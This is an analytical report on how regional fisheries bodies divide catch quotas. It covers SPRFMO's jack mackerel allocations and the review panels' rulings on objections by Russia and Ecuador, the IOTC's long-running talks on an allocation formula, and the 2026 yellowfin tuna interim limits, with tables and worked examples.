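At its first meeting, which opened in January 2013, the commission limited that year's catch on the high seas and in Chile's waters to 360,000 tonnes and divided it in proportion to 2010 catches. For one year, it moved 10 per cent of each of the other quotas to Chile. Peru's reported 2010 catch of 40,516 tonnes gave it a quota of 20,707 tonnes before that transfer, and the other 2010 catches can be estimated by applying the same ratio to the other pre-transfer quotas.

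| | 2010 catch, tonnes (approx.) | Share of 2010 catch | 2013 quota after transfer, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 464,800 | 66.0% | 249,796 |
| European Union | 67,500 | 9.6% | 31,046 |
| China | 63,600 | 9.0% | 29,256 |
| Vanuatu | 45,900 | 6.5% | 21,116 |
| Peru (high seas) | 40,500 | 5.8% | 18,636 |
| Faroe Islands | 11,600 | 1.7% | 5,355 |
| South Korea | 8,200 | 1.2% | 3,764 |
| Belize | 2,200 | 0.3% | 1,031 |
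| Russia | none accepted (41,315 reported) | none | none |

The choice of 2010 suited the distant-water fleets. The EU's catch was falling but had not yet collapsed, and a 2011 base year would have left it with almost no record. Vanuatu's share came at least partly from foreign companies. The Center for Public Integrity found a Greek-owned firm running three trawlers under Vanuatu's flag, outside the EU's quota. A longer reference period would probably have favoured Chile, though the one-year transfer raised its share to 69 per cent. The voluntary catch limits also began in 2010, so any state that held back that year received a smaller quota.

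Russia got nothing because of a dispute over one ship. It had reported 41,315 tonnes for 2010, all from the *Lafayette*, a former oil tanker that a Hong Kong group had rebuilt as a floating fish factory. French inspectors had found no fishing gear on board in January 2010. Peru's records showed that four Peruvian vessels had transferred 31,275 tonnes to the ship that year, so the two states had apparently counted much of the same fish. Russia replied that under its law a vessel with a quota could hire others to help fill it. SPRFMO's secretariat could not verify the catch and left it out of the data.

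### Russia's objection in 2013

SPRFMO's treaty allows objections on two grounds, unjustifiable discrimination and conflict with the law. Russia objected on both, and its case, the first under the treaty, went to a review panel. The objecting state picks one panellist, the commission's chair picks another, and the two sides agree on a third to preside.

Russia claimed 19,944 tonnes, the quota it would have received based on its reported catch. It argued that other states had also submitted incomplete data without losing their quotas, and that using a single year discriminated against any state that had not fished that year. It added that the commission had ignored most of the treaty's criteria for allocation, including Russia's older catches and scientific work. Chile, New Zealand and the EU answered that the data were unreliable, and Chile and New Zealand noted that Russia had not opposed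 the use of 2010 when the commission adopted it. The commission's chair said that members had only divided up a severe cut in an emergency and had not attempted a proper allocation.

The SPRFMO Review Panel accepted that the emergency had left no time for a full allocation. It treated Russia's exclusion as the unplanned result of two choices: to rely on 2010 catches and to disregard the *Lafayette*. But it found no convincing argument for giving nothing to a state with a long connection to the fishery, or for the "potential windfall" to the others, some of which might have entered only after the treaty talks began. It concluded that the decision unjustifiably discriminated against Russia but did not conflict with the treaty or other law.

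The panel gave Russia much less than it had claimed. Other states had already planned their season around their quotas, so the panel would not let Russia take 19,944 tonnes. Russia could fish only once it concluded that the others were unlikely to reach the 360,000-tonne limit, and had to stop when the total catch reached it. SPRFMO's *Russian Federation accepts Recommendations* (2013) records that Russia agreed. Reported catches that year were 353,123 tonnes, less than 7,000 tonnes below the limit.

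Russia gained more from the next negotiation, which gave it 13,445 tonnes for 2014. The ruling may have helped, but it offered little to true newcomers because it relied heavily on Russia's history in the fishery. Although the panel criticized the windfall to recent arrivals, its remedy left their quotas unchanged.

### Ecuador's objection in 2018

Ecuador had almost no high-seas catch record and first received a quota, of 1,100 tonnes, in 2015. At a meeting in January 2017, the commission agreed on percentage shares that would apply through 2021. Ecuador missed the meeting because of the aftermath of an earthquake. It wrote to ask for 5,690 tonnes, but the letter arrived during the meeting and the members did not agree to the request. They gave Peru and South Korea more than a proportional increase and Cuba its first 1,100 tonnes. Ecuador's share came to 0.24 per cent.

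A year later Ecuador asked for 6,500 tonnes, the least it thought would make a single used vessel profitable. The commission kept to the percentages and gave it 1,377. In its objection, Ecuador argued that the commission had relied only on past catches, which put a small developing state without a catch record at a disadvantage. It wanted the extra fish to come from the part of the overall catch limit that the commission set aside for the national waters of Peru and Ecuador, which its measure did not cover.

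In *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2018), a new SPRFMO review panel rejected the claim. It held that the commission had a "wide margin of discretion", because the treaties list the interests of developing states among the factors to consider but give them no particular weight. But an allocation based on past catch alone could exceed that margin. The commission had granted Ecuador its first quota even though Ecuador had no high-seas catch, which helped to show that the commission had considered other factors.

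The panel also found no discrimination, because members had considered Ecuador's requests even though they came late, and many of the states with larger quotas were also developing states. The panel warned that a sustained failure to increase Ecuador's quota could eventually amount to discrimination, but said this point "has not yet been reached". It did not say how many years or tonnes would be enough. The standard is therefore hard to use, because a newcomer must remain at a disadvantage for an unknown period before it can win.

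Ecuador received no remedy, because the panel thought that drawing on the set-aside could increase the total catch. The panel instead suggested measures such as giving states with tiny quotas the first chance to obtain quota that others wanted to transfer. Ecuador itself had transferred its whole quota to Chile every year, including in 2018, a few weeks before it objected.

In 2020, Ecuador obtained most of what it wanted by agreeing to apply the commission's measure in its own waters. Its share rose to 1.26 per cent, or about 8,600 tonnes. The increase came from the set-aside, as Ecuador had proposed in 2018, so nobody else's share fell. However, Ecuador's quota now covered its own waters as well as the high seas.

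### The 2023 reallocation

By 2022 the stock had recovered, and Chile wanted a larger share. It held 64.6 per cent of the overall limit but had taken 78.3 per cent of the catch from 2017 to 2021, partly by using quota that other members had transferred to it. Belize, the Cook Islands and Panama wanted their first quotas. In February 2023 the commission adopted new percentages for 2023 to 2032 by 13 votes to 3, with China, Peru and Russia against. The figures come from the SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023), which followed another Russian objection.

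| | Share of overall limit, 2022 | Share, 2023 | Quota 2022, tonnes | Quota 2023, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 64.56% | 66.37% | 581,074 | 716,758 |
| European Union | 6.11% | 5.63% | 54,977 | 60,758 |
| Russia | 3.28% | 3.02% | 29,543 | 32,649 |
| Ecuador | 1.26% | 1.16% | 11,374 | 12,570 |
| Belize, Cook Islands and Panama, each | none | 0.10% | none | 1,100 |

Every existing share except Chile's fell by about 7.9 per cent, including those of small holders such as Cuba and Ecuador. Chile received about six-sevenths of the share that the others gave up, and the three newcomers divided the rest. Each newcomer got 1,100 tonnes, which matched what Ecuador and Cuba had first received but was far below the 6,500 tonnes that Ecuador had said one vessel needed. Russia predicted that the newcomers would transfer their quotas to Chile. Such a quota could still be worth something to a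 state without a fleet, but it would not help the state build one.

No member lost tonnage, because the same package raised the overall limit by 20 per cent, to 1,080,000 tonnes. The scientists had recommended 15 per cent, though they thought either increase was very unlikely to endanger the stock. The extra rise made the deal more attractive, but no member needed it to avoid losing tonnage. With 15 per cent, the members whose shares fell would still have had quotas about 6 per cent larger than before, and Chile's would have grown by about 18 per cent. The panel observed that members should set the total first, independently of how they divide it.

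Russia complained that the commission had cut its share without its consent and had rewarded Chile for catching fish under other states' quotas. The panel held that the treaty did not require consent, and it did not find the uniform cut itself discriminatory, but it found that the procedure discriminated against Russia. Members had negotiated for only five days over shares meant to last ten years. Three of the six members with substantial recent catches voted against the result, while the votes in favour came largely from members that had no quota or transferred what they had. The panel recommended a limit of 33,974 tonnes for Russia, between the 32,649 it had received and the 35,452 it claimed.

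The 2023 percentages lasted one year. In February 2024 the members agreed by consensus on a new allocation for the next decade (World Fishing, 2024), which still appears to hold in 2026. In March the commission raised the limit for the high seas and the waters of Chile and Ecuador by 7.9 per cent, from 1,419,119 to 1,531,071 tonnes (SPRFMO, *Annex 7a CMM 01 Trachurus murphyi*). Russia's quota rose by the same percentage, according to the Russian fisheries institute VNIRO (2026), so its share did not change. The growth of the stock has made agreement easier. The limit has more than quadrupled since 2013, and the members have not yet had to divide a large cut under these shares.

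Chile also continues to build its catch record with other states' quotas. SPRFMO's *2026 transfers* (2026) lists 31,100 tonnes from China and 15,000 from Russia in November alone. A decree from Subpesca, Chile's fisheries authority, counts catches made with transferred quota as Chile's own participation in the fishery. Under the commission's rules, transfers do not prejudice future allocations, but the 2023 SPRFMO Review Panel held that such a clause cannot stop members from considering the resulting catches. A state that transfers quota to Chile now may therefore strengthen Chile's claim to a larger share later.

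## The Indian Ocean talks on an allocation formula, 2011 to 2026

The South Pacific commission divided its first jack mackerel quotas at one meeting, using one year's catches. The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) has instead tried to agree on a general formula first. Its Technical Committee on Allocation Criteria first met in Nairobi in February 2011 and had not produced a formula by the end of its sixteenth meeting, in Perth in February 2026. Many of the members are developing coastal states, and the committee's reports record in unusual detail their objections to allocating by past catch and the replies to them.

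### What the two sides wanted

The IOTC has about 30 members. According to IPNLF, a foundation that promotes pole-and-line tuna fishing, they include coastal states such as India, Indonesia, Kenya and the Maldives, and members with distant-water fleets such as China, the EU, Japan and South Korea. The EU is also a coastal member, because the French islands of Réunion and Mayotte are in the Indian Ocean.

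Until 2020 the two groups negotiated from rival texts. Coastal states wanted each state to receive credit for all past catches in its waters, whatever flag the vessel flew. The EU, supported by South Korea, proposed that the flag state keep 90 per cent of that credit. The committee then began work on a single draft, in which it included the competing positions as alternative wordings. The distant-water members had hardly changed their position by July 2025, when the committee met in Zanzibar. Perraudeau, who described that meeting for IPNLF, writes that the EU, Japan and South Korea still wanted their long-standing activity in the region to determine future shares.

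The coastal states jointly oppose the flag rule, but they are less united than that suggests. In Zanzibar, one member wanted to give priority to the needs of developing states that had not managed to build a fleet. Several coastal states with catch histories in their own waters disagreed because they did not want to be penalized for having fished (IOTC, 2025).

Quentin Hanich, a University of Wollongong researcher who became the committee's independent chair in 2024, has tried to narrow the talks. That October the members agreed to start with five species (yellowfin, bigeye, skipjack, albacore and swordfish) and use three criteria. They aimed to send the commission a proposal in 2027, but Hanich's later timetable allowed until 2028. They have also agreed on the outline of a system that would let governments sell, give or swap quota for a single year. These transfers are not meant to affect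 long-term shares, though a similar clause proved weak in the South Pacific.

Hanich treats the formula as a package in which "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". This protects members from being held to a concession when they have received nothing in return, but it also makes each of them reluctant to concede first. Members have to decide which past catches count and how much weight those catches carry, and they do not want to settle either question before they know the answer to the other. The secretariat has built an online tool that calculates quotas for different combinations of choices, so delegates can see the whole package and how much quota they would lose with each concession.

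### Whose history is a catch in another state's waters?

Suppose the owner of a Spanish vessel pays to fish in the waters of Seychelles, and the vessel catches 1,000 tonnes of tuna there. The owner may sell the fish, but IOTC members disagree about whether the EU or Seychelles may cite the 1,000 tonnes when IOTC works out quotas. Counting catch by flag would add the tonnage to the EU's catch history, while counting it by zone would add it to Seychelles' history, even though Seychelles' own vessels caught none of the fish. The amounts at stake are large, because the EU fleet and other European-owned vessels caught around three million tonnes of tropical tuna in the waters of Indian Ocean coastal states over about 40 years.

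The secretariat first has to work out where the fish were caught. IOTC's rules let longline vessels report their catches by squares of five degrees of latitude and longitude. Near the equator these squares are about 300 nautical miles across, wider than a 200-mile national zone. When a square covers both a national zone and the high seas, the secretariat divides the catch in proportion to area. In Zanzibar some members wanted to count the whole catch in such a square as high-seas catch unless the coastal state could prove otherwise, for example with an access agreement. Others replied that some coastal states lacked the vessel-tracking and catch data to prove this.

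The method matters because every option under discussion credits high-seas catches to the flag state. Before the Perth meeting, on Hanich's instruction, the secretariat set its simulation tool to count catches in these squares as high-seas catches unless there was evidence of an access arrangement. After an objection, all members but one agreed to return to the proportional method, according to IOTC's *Report of the 16th Technical Committee on Allocation Criteria* (2026). Except for small coastal boats, the draft rules would still count a catch reported without location data as a high-seas catch, so a distant-water fleet could gain from its own poor reporting.

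Better records are possible. In IOTC's *Chair's Paper on Catch Attribution* (2025), Hanich points out that members of the western and central Pacific commission submit detailed records for their industrial fleets in national zones and on the high seas. China, the EU, Japan and South Korea belong to both that commission and the IOTC.

Even when the location of a catch is known, members disagree about who should get credit for it. Coastal states rely on their sovereign rights over the fish in their zones. At a commission meeting in 2018, they compared themselves to orchard owners who let visitors pick and keep apples without giving them any claim to the trees. Some distant-water members answer that the catches came from their own fishing capacity and contracts they had paid for, and that tuna migrate. Migration does weaken the comparison, since a tuna, unlike an apple tree, may spend much of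 its life elsewhere. But it is a poor reason to give the flag state all the credit, because the fish were in the coastal state's zone when the vessel caught them, and the vessel needed permission to be there.

### What access agreements give a fleet

Hanich's paper cites research he co-wrote on 12 EU access agreements and the United States' tuna treaty with Pacific island states. The research found no evidence that any of these agreements paid for catch history. The EU agreements run for three to six years, and most renew automatically. All of them recognize the coastal state's sovereign rights, and none mentions future catch history. They do not expressly reserve that history for the coastal state either, but a temporary licence is weak grounds for inferring that the EU gained a permanent claim to it.

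The dispute over old catch records is also partly about the future price of access, because the attribution rule would change what a coastal state can sell. If the coastal state gets the credit, foreign fleets would have to get quota from it as well as access. If the flag state gets the credit, the coastal state could still set fees, but it could license only foreign fleets that already had quota. It might even have to buy quota from another member to develop a fleet in its own waters.

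Existing agreements may also make it harder for coastal states to press their case. Access fees are an important source of revenue for some of them, and the agreements can bring development aid and local jobs. A government that depends on this income has reason to be careful about opposing a member whose fleet provides it, especially when an agreement is due for renewal. The evidence for such pressure is indirect, and coastal states have openly opposed the flag rule for years. But at two meetings in 2022, distant-water members raised a possible link between fishing under these agreements and future quotas, and the members then debated what rights the agreements create.

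### The merged option of 2026

Hanich's paper set out four ways to attribute these catches, ranging from full credit for the coastal state to full credit for the flag state. One compromise would have given the coastal state the credit but guaranteed the foreign fleet continued access for a time. In his example, a coastal state, Beach, has a quota of 20,000 tonnes, and vessels from another state, Ship, have a catch record of 2,000 tonnes in Beach's waters. Beach would give Ship's vessels priority for up to 2,000 tonnes a year and would still set the fees.

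The members did not include that guarantee in the two options they recorded in Zanzibar. One of these moved all the credit to the coastal state in stages. The other began with the flag state and moved an unspecified percentage. In Perth they merged the two:

- In year 1, X per cent of the catch history that foreign vessels built up in a state's waters passes to that state.
- Over the next Z years, the percentage rises in steps to Y, where it stays.
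- The flag state keeps the rest.

If the steps are equal, the coastal state's percentage in year t, up to year Z + 1, is:

percentage = X + (Y − X) × (t − 1) ÷ Z

Take the invented states Arden and Corin again, with new figures. Arden, the distant-water state, has caught an average of 60,000 tonnes a year, half of it on the high seas and half in Corin's waters. Corin's own vessels have caught 5,000 tonnes. Let X be 20, Y be 80 and Z be 10 years, the transition period proposed in earlier discussions.

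| | Share of Arden's catch in Corin's waters that passes to Corin | Arden's catch history, tonnes | Corin's catch history, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rule | none | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| Year 1 | 20% (6,000 tonnes) | 54,000 | 11,000 |
| Year 6 | 50% (15,000 tonnes) | 45,000 | 20,000 |
| Year 11 onwards | 80% (24,000 tonnes) | 36,000 | 29,000 |

Corin's history grows almost sixfold without its vessels catching any more fish. Other values of X and Y, which can each be anything from 0 to 100, could give a very different result. Corin's history would never exceed 8,000 tonnes if Y were 10, as in the EU's old proposal, but it would be 35,000 tonnes from the first year if X were 100. The single text that the members had agreed on therefore still allowed both of the original positions.

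Hanich had suggested a way to narrow the range. The coastal state and the flag state would each permanently receive 20 per cent of the credit, and the members would negotiate the remaining 60 per cent. If they failed to agree, it would create a shared quota that either state could fish in the coastal state's waters. The members were unsure how a shared quota would work and decided not to discuss it further. In Zanzibar, one member had already ruled out anything less than full credit for the coastal state.

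### The three parts of the draft formula

Attribution matters only to the extent that the formula uses catch history. The structure Hanich presented in Perth would divide the total catch limit for each species into three parts. Members had not agreed to the percentages, which he based on his consultations with them.

| Part of the total | Percentage | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5–10% | Every current member, probably in equal shares |
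| Special requirements | 10–25% | Developing states, probably only coastal ones |
| Fishing interest | 65–85% | Members according to their catch history or a proxy based on their zones |

The baseline reflects the equal right of all states to fish on the high seas. If about 30 members divided 10 per cent of the limit equally, each would receive only about a third of one per cent.

The part for special requirements draws on the duty in the Fish Stocks Agreement not to place a disproportionate burden on developing states. Hanich drafted three ways to divide this part. Each would give 40 per cent of it, in equal shares, to small island developing states and the least developed countries, and 20 per cent to states that meet at least two indicators, such as high fish consumption per person or heavy reliance on fish exports. They differ mainly in how they use national income to distribute the rest.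 One member wanted the indicators to use absolute values instead of per-person figures, which would favour populous states. States would lose eligibility as they grew richer.

The largest part would go to "fishing interest", a term that some members dislike because they do not want it to replace catch history. Under a proposal from Australia, a member could choose to base its claim on its past catches or on the size of its EEZ. The zone would stand in for biomass, the weight of fish living there. A revised version adjusts for the fact that some regions hold more tuna than others:

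claim = zone's share of the IOTC area × regional biomass weighting × recommended total catch

The members would then scale all the claims down to fit the limit.

The adjustment is rough because nobody can measure how much tuna is in each zone. The secretariat told members that aerial and acoustic surveys have not worked well for tuna and that environmental data do not reliably predict where the fish are. Even within one region, some zones are more productive than others. The members agreed to have an independent scientist review the method if they could find the money.

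Members also disagree about who may use the proxy and how to calculate it. One member thought that only coastal states without a catch history should be allowed to use it. India proposed letting coastal states combine the two measures and having distant-water fleets reduce their share over a transition period. Somalia wanted to compare each zone with its own part of the Indian Ocean instead of the whole. Measuring zones also makes quota depend on who owns disputed territory. Mauritius told the committee that no other state may receive an allocation for the Chagos Archipelago or the island of Tromelin, while France maintains that Tromelin is French.

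### A worked example of the draft

Suppose Arden and Corin share a limit of 100,000 tonnes with Dorva, a developing coastal state whose own boats catch 35,000 tonnes a year in its waters. The baseline is 10 per cent of the limit, special requirements 20 per cent and fishing interest 70 per cent. The three states divide the baseline equally, and Corin and Dorva divide the special requirements part equally. Arden therefore has 3,333 tonnes, and Corin and Dorva have 13,333 each, before the three states divide the fishing interest part.

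Under the flag rule, Arden has 60 per cent of the catch history, Corin 5 per cent and Dorva 35 per cent, and they divide the remaining 70,000 tonnes in those proportions. If 80 per cent of Arden's catch in Corin's waters is credited to Corin instead, the proportions become 36, 29 and 35 per cent.

Finally, suppose that the flag rule stays and Corin chooses the proxy. Corin's zone covers 25 per cent of the area, and its region has a biomass weighting of 1.2, so it claims 30,000 tonnes. Arden and Dorva keep their claims of 60,000 and 35,000. The claims total 125,000 tonnes, so the members have to multiply each by 0.56 to fit them into 70,000.

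| Quota, tonnes (rounded) | Arden | Corin | Dorva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch history alone, flag rule | 60,000 | 5,000 | 35,000 |
| Draft formula, flag rule | 45,333 | 16,833 | 37,833 |
| Draft formula, 80% of zone catch credited to Corin | 28,533 | 33,633 | 37,833 |
| Draft formula, flag rule, Corin uses the zone proxy | 36,933 | 30,133 | 32,933 |

Crediting the catch to Corin takes quota only from Arden. The proxy gives Corin a similar quota, but more than a third of the gain comes from Dorva, because increasing the total claims shrinks the other states' shares. A coastal state with a large catch of its own can therefore support the zone rule for attribution and still have doubts about the proxy. Arden would lose less under the proxy than under an 80 per cent transfer, which may make the proxy a more promising compromise than it first appears.

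Raising the special part's percentage hurts a state only if its share of the fishing-interest part is larger than its share of the special part. Neither Corin nor Dorva is in that position in the example, so Hanich's argument that the increase would harm developing countries' hopes of expanding, by leaving less for fishing interest, does not apply to them. It could well apply to some states in a commission with many developing members, where each would receive a much smaller share of the special part.

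### The exemption for small-scale fishing

All these calculations assume that quotas cover the whole catch. The secretariat estimates that the fisheries IOTC classifies as artisanal or coastal take about 40 per cent of the catch of the five species. It warns that the data are very poor and that the true figure is probably higher. IPNLF puts the artisanal share of IOTC catches at 50 per cent.

India wants to permanently exclude small-scale fisheries in coastal states' zones from the quota system. It would define a small-scale vessel as any tuna vessel under 24 metres that fishes only in national waters. It argues that such boats help feed and employ millions of coastal households, and that industrial quotas would disrupt their lives. Several coastal states add that regulating small boats close to shore would infringe their sovereignty.

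Other members fear that the artisanal exemption would leave too much of the catch uncontrolled. Hanich proposed letting coastal states identify their own artisanal fleets, but some members worried that states would label large vessels artisanal to avoid quotas. A narrower draft would cover only small boats that support local livelihoods and mainly supply domestic consumers, but it leaves the maximum length and tonnage blank. This definition would probably exempt much less than 40 per cent of the catch, but the committee cannot say how much less because national reports lack the necessary data.

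The draft would require each coastal state to estimate its small-scale catch, and that amount would be set aside from the quotas. One disputed clause would have IOTC notify a state whose small boats exceeded the estimate by more than 20 per cent. If the set-aside were 40,000 tonnes out of a limit of 100,000, small boats could catch 48,000 without triggering a notice, and the total could reach 108,000 tonnes even if every other fleet kept to its quota. A review would follow only if the excess occurred three years in a row or in more than three years out of five.

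The exemption also affects catch history. Somalia objected to including artisanal catches in the records used for industrial quotas. If IOTC counted them, a state could use its small boats' catches to claim an industrial quota while those boats continued to fish outside the system. Hanich has proposed a general principle that would prevent this by counting an area's catch towards quotas only if the quotas also apply there. Under this principle, India and other states with large coastal fleets could have to give up much of their catch history if they wanted a full exemption.

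### States that join later

The committee has spent much less time on states that have not yet joined. Its members generally agree that only current members should receive the baseline, and that they can deal with newcomers case by case. A separate part of the framework would address the duty not to discriminate against new entrants. Only full members could receive transferred quota, so a state would have to join before it could buy any.

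Developing coastal states that already belong to IOTC would benefit from this rule. A fixed baseline would give them an established position, which each later entrant would threaten to dilute. A newcomer would have to bargain alone with all the existing members, much as Ecuador did in the South Pacific. Such a case may arise in practice. In May 2026 the commission granted cooperating non-member status to Panama and renewed it for Liberia, neither of which has a coast on the Indian Ocean.

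### Calls to end the committee

The Perth meeting was meant to decide whether the talks should continue. Perraudeau had written that they could fail there, and suggested that IOTC might then turn to a non-binding list of criteria or to separate limits for each species. Experience in the Atlantic suggests that if the criteria had no weights, members would repeat the same argument in each quota negotiation.

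The members left Perth without agreeing on the committee's future. One wanted to end it, and another wanted to suspend it until there was progress on the main disputes. Others defended it as the only forum for detailed discussion of allocation. Hanich had also offered to draft a proposal from the quotas members wanted, if they sent him those figures with supporting data and principles. Some members thought it was too early to discuss numbers, while others wanted to work toward discussing them.

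The commission took up the question in May 2026. IOTC (2026) lists four unresolved issues: the attribution of past catches, jurisdiction over coastal waters, artisanal fishing and the needs of developing states. The reference period was also undecided. Better data would help with some of these but would not settle the attribution dispute, because members disagree about who should get credit for a catch even when they know exactly where the vessel fished.

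Delay also harms some members less than others. IOTC already has interim catch limits for tropical tunas, including national limits for yellowfin that it revised at the same session. It used catch history in setting recent limits. Some members cited the interim limits as a reason to question whether the committee was still relevant. Coastal states replied that temporary limits do not give them enough certainty to invest in fleets. An established fleet can keep fishing under interim limits, but a state that hopes to build one has to persuade investors that it will have fish to catch.

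Some members wanted to end the committee immediately, while others proposed considering that step in 2027 if the next year brought no clear progress. Others warned that failure could lead states to seek arrangements outside IOTC. The commission decided to continue and supported further work on zone size and regional biomass "alongside historical catches". This gave coastal states some recognition of their claim without reducing the weight of past catch by any specific amount. The commission put off a South Korean proposal for formal terms of reference, which the committee still lacks. It also gave members five more years, well past the 2028 target, to submit historical data that the committee needs, and acknowledged that this could delay the talks.

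The commission asked the committee to meet online in October to see whether a revised work plan was possible and whether an in-person meeting in February 2027 would be useful. India offered to host the February meeting. IOTC's notice for the online session, *17th Meeting of the Technical Committee on Allocation Criteria (TCAC)*, gives the dates as 13 and 14 October 2026. IOTC appears not to have published the result by early December.

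## Indian Ocean yellowfin tuna: national limits without an agreed formula

The Indian Ocean commission limited the catch of yellowfin, a large tuna eaten canned or as steaks, without waiting for its criteria committee. Its members set the first interim limits in 2016, after scientists found the stock overfished. They have revised the limits several times since, most importantly in 2019, 2021 and 2026, without ever agreeing on a rule for dividing the catch. At least one member objected to each of those three plans.

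### The plans of 2019 and 2021

The 2019 plan limited the catches of particular fleets according to their fishing gear. The EU's purse seiners, which encircle whole schools with a net, could catch 77,694 tonnes a year, and Iran's gillnet boats could catch 32,623. IOTC's *Annual Catch Limit Tables for Yellowfin Tuna* (2026) list 11 fleets from nine members, with limits totalling about 220,000 tonnes, but no limit for Oman. When a fleet exceeded its limit, IOTC deducted the excess from the fleet's limits over the next two years.

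Repeated deductions could push a limit below zero. Indonesia's purse seiners started with a limit of 4,833 tonnes and kept exceeding it, so their calculated limit for 2024 was minus 8,160 tonnes. The fleet caught 5,814 tonnes that year. These figures relied on IOTC's estimates of Indonesia's catch. In 2026 the commission noted that if it used Indonesia's national reports instead, nothing would be deducted from Indonesia's limit.

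In June 2021 the members adopted a single limit for each of the main fishing members, and SeafoodSource's *Concerns emerge that IOTC yellowfin tuna agreement could flop* puts the agreed total at about 401,000 tonnes. Comoros, India, Indonesia, Iran, Madagascar and Oman soon announced that they would object. By the following February, FiskerForum was reporting that six members had objected, with Somalia in place of Comoros.

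India's fisheries department argued that the plan should have targeted large industrial fleets instead of small-scale fishers, according to Saving Seafood's *India objects to IOTC yellowfin tuna stock-rebuilding plan* (2021). Indonesia also cited harm to small-scale fishing, according to SeafoodSource's *Oman, Indonesia submit official objection to IOTC yellowfin rebuilding plan*. But its complaint was partly about its catch record, which IOTC had re-estimated with a method based on data more than ten years old, according to Perishable News' *Joint Statement On The Conclusion of the 25th Session of the IOTC*, a text by conservation groups.

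The objections left three plans in force for one stock. The FAO's lawyers had advised that a country that objects to a measure remains bound by the previous version. India therefore stayed under a plan from 2018, while Iran, Madagascar, Oman and Somalia stayed under the one from 2019, according to IOTC (2026). Indonesia later withdrew its objection and has had a limit under the 2021 plan since 2025.

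In 2024 the members under the 2021 plan caught about 262,000 tonnes, 12 per cent less than their combined base limits. This shortfall is weak evidence of general restraint, because the Maldives alone accounted for about 60 per cent of it. Yemen caught almost twice its limit. The six states that had objected took nearly all of the remaining 228,000 tonnes caught that year. Oman's catch had grown from about 7,200 tonnes in 2014 to almost 89,000 in 2024.

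A 2024 stock assessment nevertheless found that yellowfin was no longer overfished. Scientists advised limiting the total catch to about 421,000 tonnes, their median estimate of the most the stock could sustain (range 416,000 to 430,000). The catch in 2024 was 489,742 tonnes.

### Two drafts and a vote

The members had two proposals before them at their May 2026 meeting in the Maldives. In *On an Interim Plan for Rebuilding the Indian Ocean Yellowfin Tuna Stock* (2026), Tanzania, Kenya and Mauritius objected that the 2021 limits relied heavily on historical catches and gave about seven members 80 per cent of the total. They wanted to freeze the limits of the largest harvesters and give members with smaller catches another 61,000 tonnes. They counted 81,000 tonnes as available and would leave the remaining 20,000 in the sea. But their table had no limits for India, Indonesia, Iran or Oman,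 and the total catch was already well above the scientific advice, so there were probably no spare fish to allocate.

The other draft, South Africa's *On Establishing Interim Catch Limits for Yellowfin Tuna* (2026), proposed a limit for every member with a substantial catch, including the objectors. It based Oman's limit on the average reported catch from 2010 to 2024, because nobody had verified the much higher recent figures. Averaging over this long period lowered the limit to 35,763 tonnes, about 40 per cent of Oman's reported 2024 catch.

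Many members asked for a single text, and Tanzania, Kenya and Mauritius withdrew their own drafts. A revised version of South Africa's draft passed on a show of hands by 21 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions, according to IOTC's *Report of the 30th Session of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission* (2026). *Resolution 26/01 On Establishing Interim Catch Limits for Yellowfin Tuna* sets a total of 436,867 tonnes for both 2027 and 2028. The table shows the main limits, with "Objected" marking states that had no limit under the 2021 plan.

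| Tonnes | Base limit, 2021 plan | Catch in 2024 | April 2026 draft | Resolution 26/01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 73,078 | 71,561 | 70,533 | 73,078 |
| Maldives | 47,195 | 26,478 | 43,333 | 47,195 |
| Indonesia | 45,426 | 56,114 | 41,819 | 45,426 |
| Iran | objected | 26,579 (gillnets only) | 38,200 | 42,000 |
| Seychelles | 39,577 | 37,813 | 39,000 | 39,577 |
| Sri Lanka | 33,245 | 33,303 | 32,045 | 33,245 |
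| India | objected | over 31,000 | 29,089 | 25,000 |
| Oman | objected | 88,942 | 35,763 | 25,000 |
| Yemen | 26,262 | 40,051 | 20,500 | 20,500 |
| China and Taiwan | 10,557 | 13,915 | 12,783 | 15,329 |
| Kenya | 3,654 | 3,639 | 5,500 | 6,000 |
| Total, with members not listed | about 401,000 | 489,742 | 429,262 | 436,867 |

*Maldives chairs tuna commission, watches EU walk away with larger quota* (Moosa, 2026) contrasts the EU's limit with the host country's, which is more than a third smaller. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the Maldives could increase its 2024 catch by 78 per cent before reaching its limit, and the EU by only 2 per cent. China and Taiwan, which IOTC had counted together, did better than either. They had exceeded their limit in each of the three previous years, and their combined limit rose by 45 per cent.

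### Why the total grew between April and May

South Africa's draft gave the total as 429,261 tonnes, and the limits in its table add up to 429,262, a difference that rounding would explain. The final total of 436,867 tonnes is also the sum of the national limits. Neither total is a round number or matches the scientific advice. This suggests that the negotiators set the national limits first and then added them up.

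South Africa's explanatory note cited the scientists' advice of 421,000 tonnes, but its total was about 8,300 tonnes higher, just inside the scientists' range. The adopted total is almost 16,000 tonnes above the advice and outside the range.

Between the draft and the vote, 14 limits rose by a combined 22,457 tonnes, counting China and Taiwan as one. Cuts to India's and Oman's limits supplied 14,852 tonnes of this, and the other 7,605 came from raising the total. Eight of the 14 returned to exactly their tonnage in the 2021 plan: the EU, Indonesia, Japan, the Maldives, Pakistan, Seychelles, South Korea and Sri Lanka. Restoring those eight took 13,471 tonnes, more than the increase in the total. The total therefore probably grew to satisfy claims, mostly from members defending limits they already had.

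Even the higher figure understates what members could catch, because Oman has until the end of 2031 to reduce its catch to 25,000 tonnes. Until then, it need only "endeavor" to cut its catch by 20 per cent a year. A first cut of that size from the 2024 level would leave Oman catching about 71,000 tonnes in 2027. If everyone else caught their full limits, the total would be about 483,000 tonnes, barely less than in 2024. ISSF, a tuna conservation foundation, also concluded that potential catches remained well above the scientific advice.

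Some members warned at the session that the limits could allow more fishing than the stock could sustain. Others answered that catches should still fall substantially if no member objected and all complied. The commission then asked its scientists to examine the effects of catches above 421,000 tonnes, including the total it had just adopted, and to report in 2027.

### Small catches and the denial of precedent

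Ten members with little or no yellowfin catch have no individual limits. South Africa, which wrote the draft, is one of them. The resolution counts 4,000 tonnes for the whole group but does not make that figure binding. Instead, each member has a threshold of 3,000 tonnes. A member that exceeds it two years in a row receives a limit equal to the lowest one in the table, currently Japan's 4,003 tonnes, unless the commission decides otherwise.

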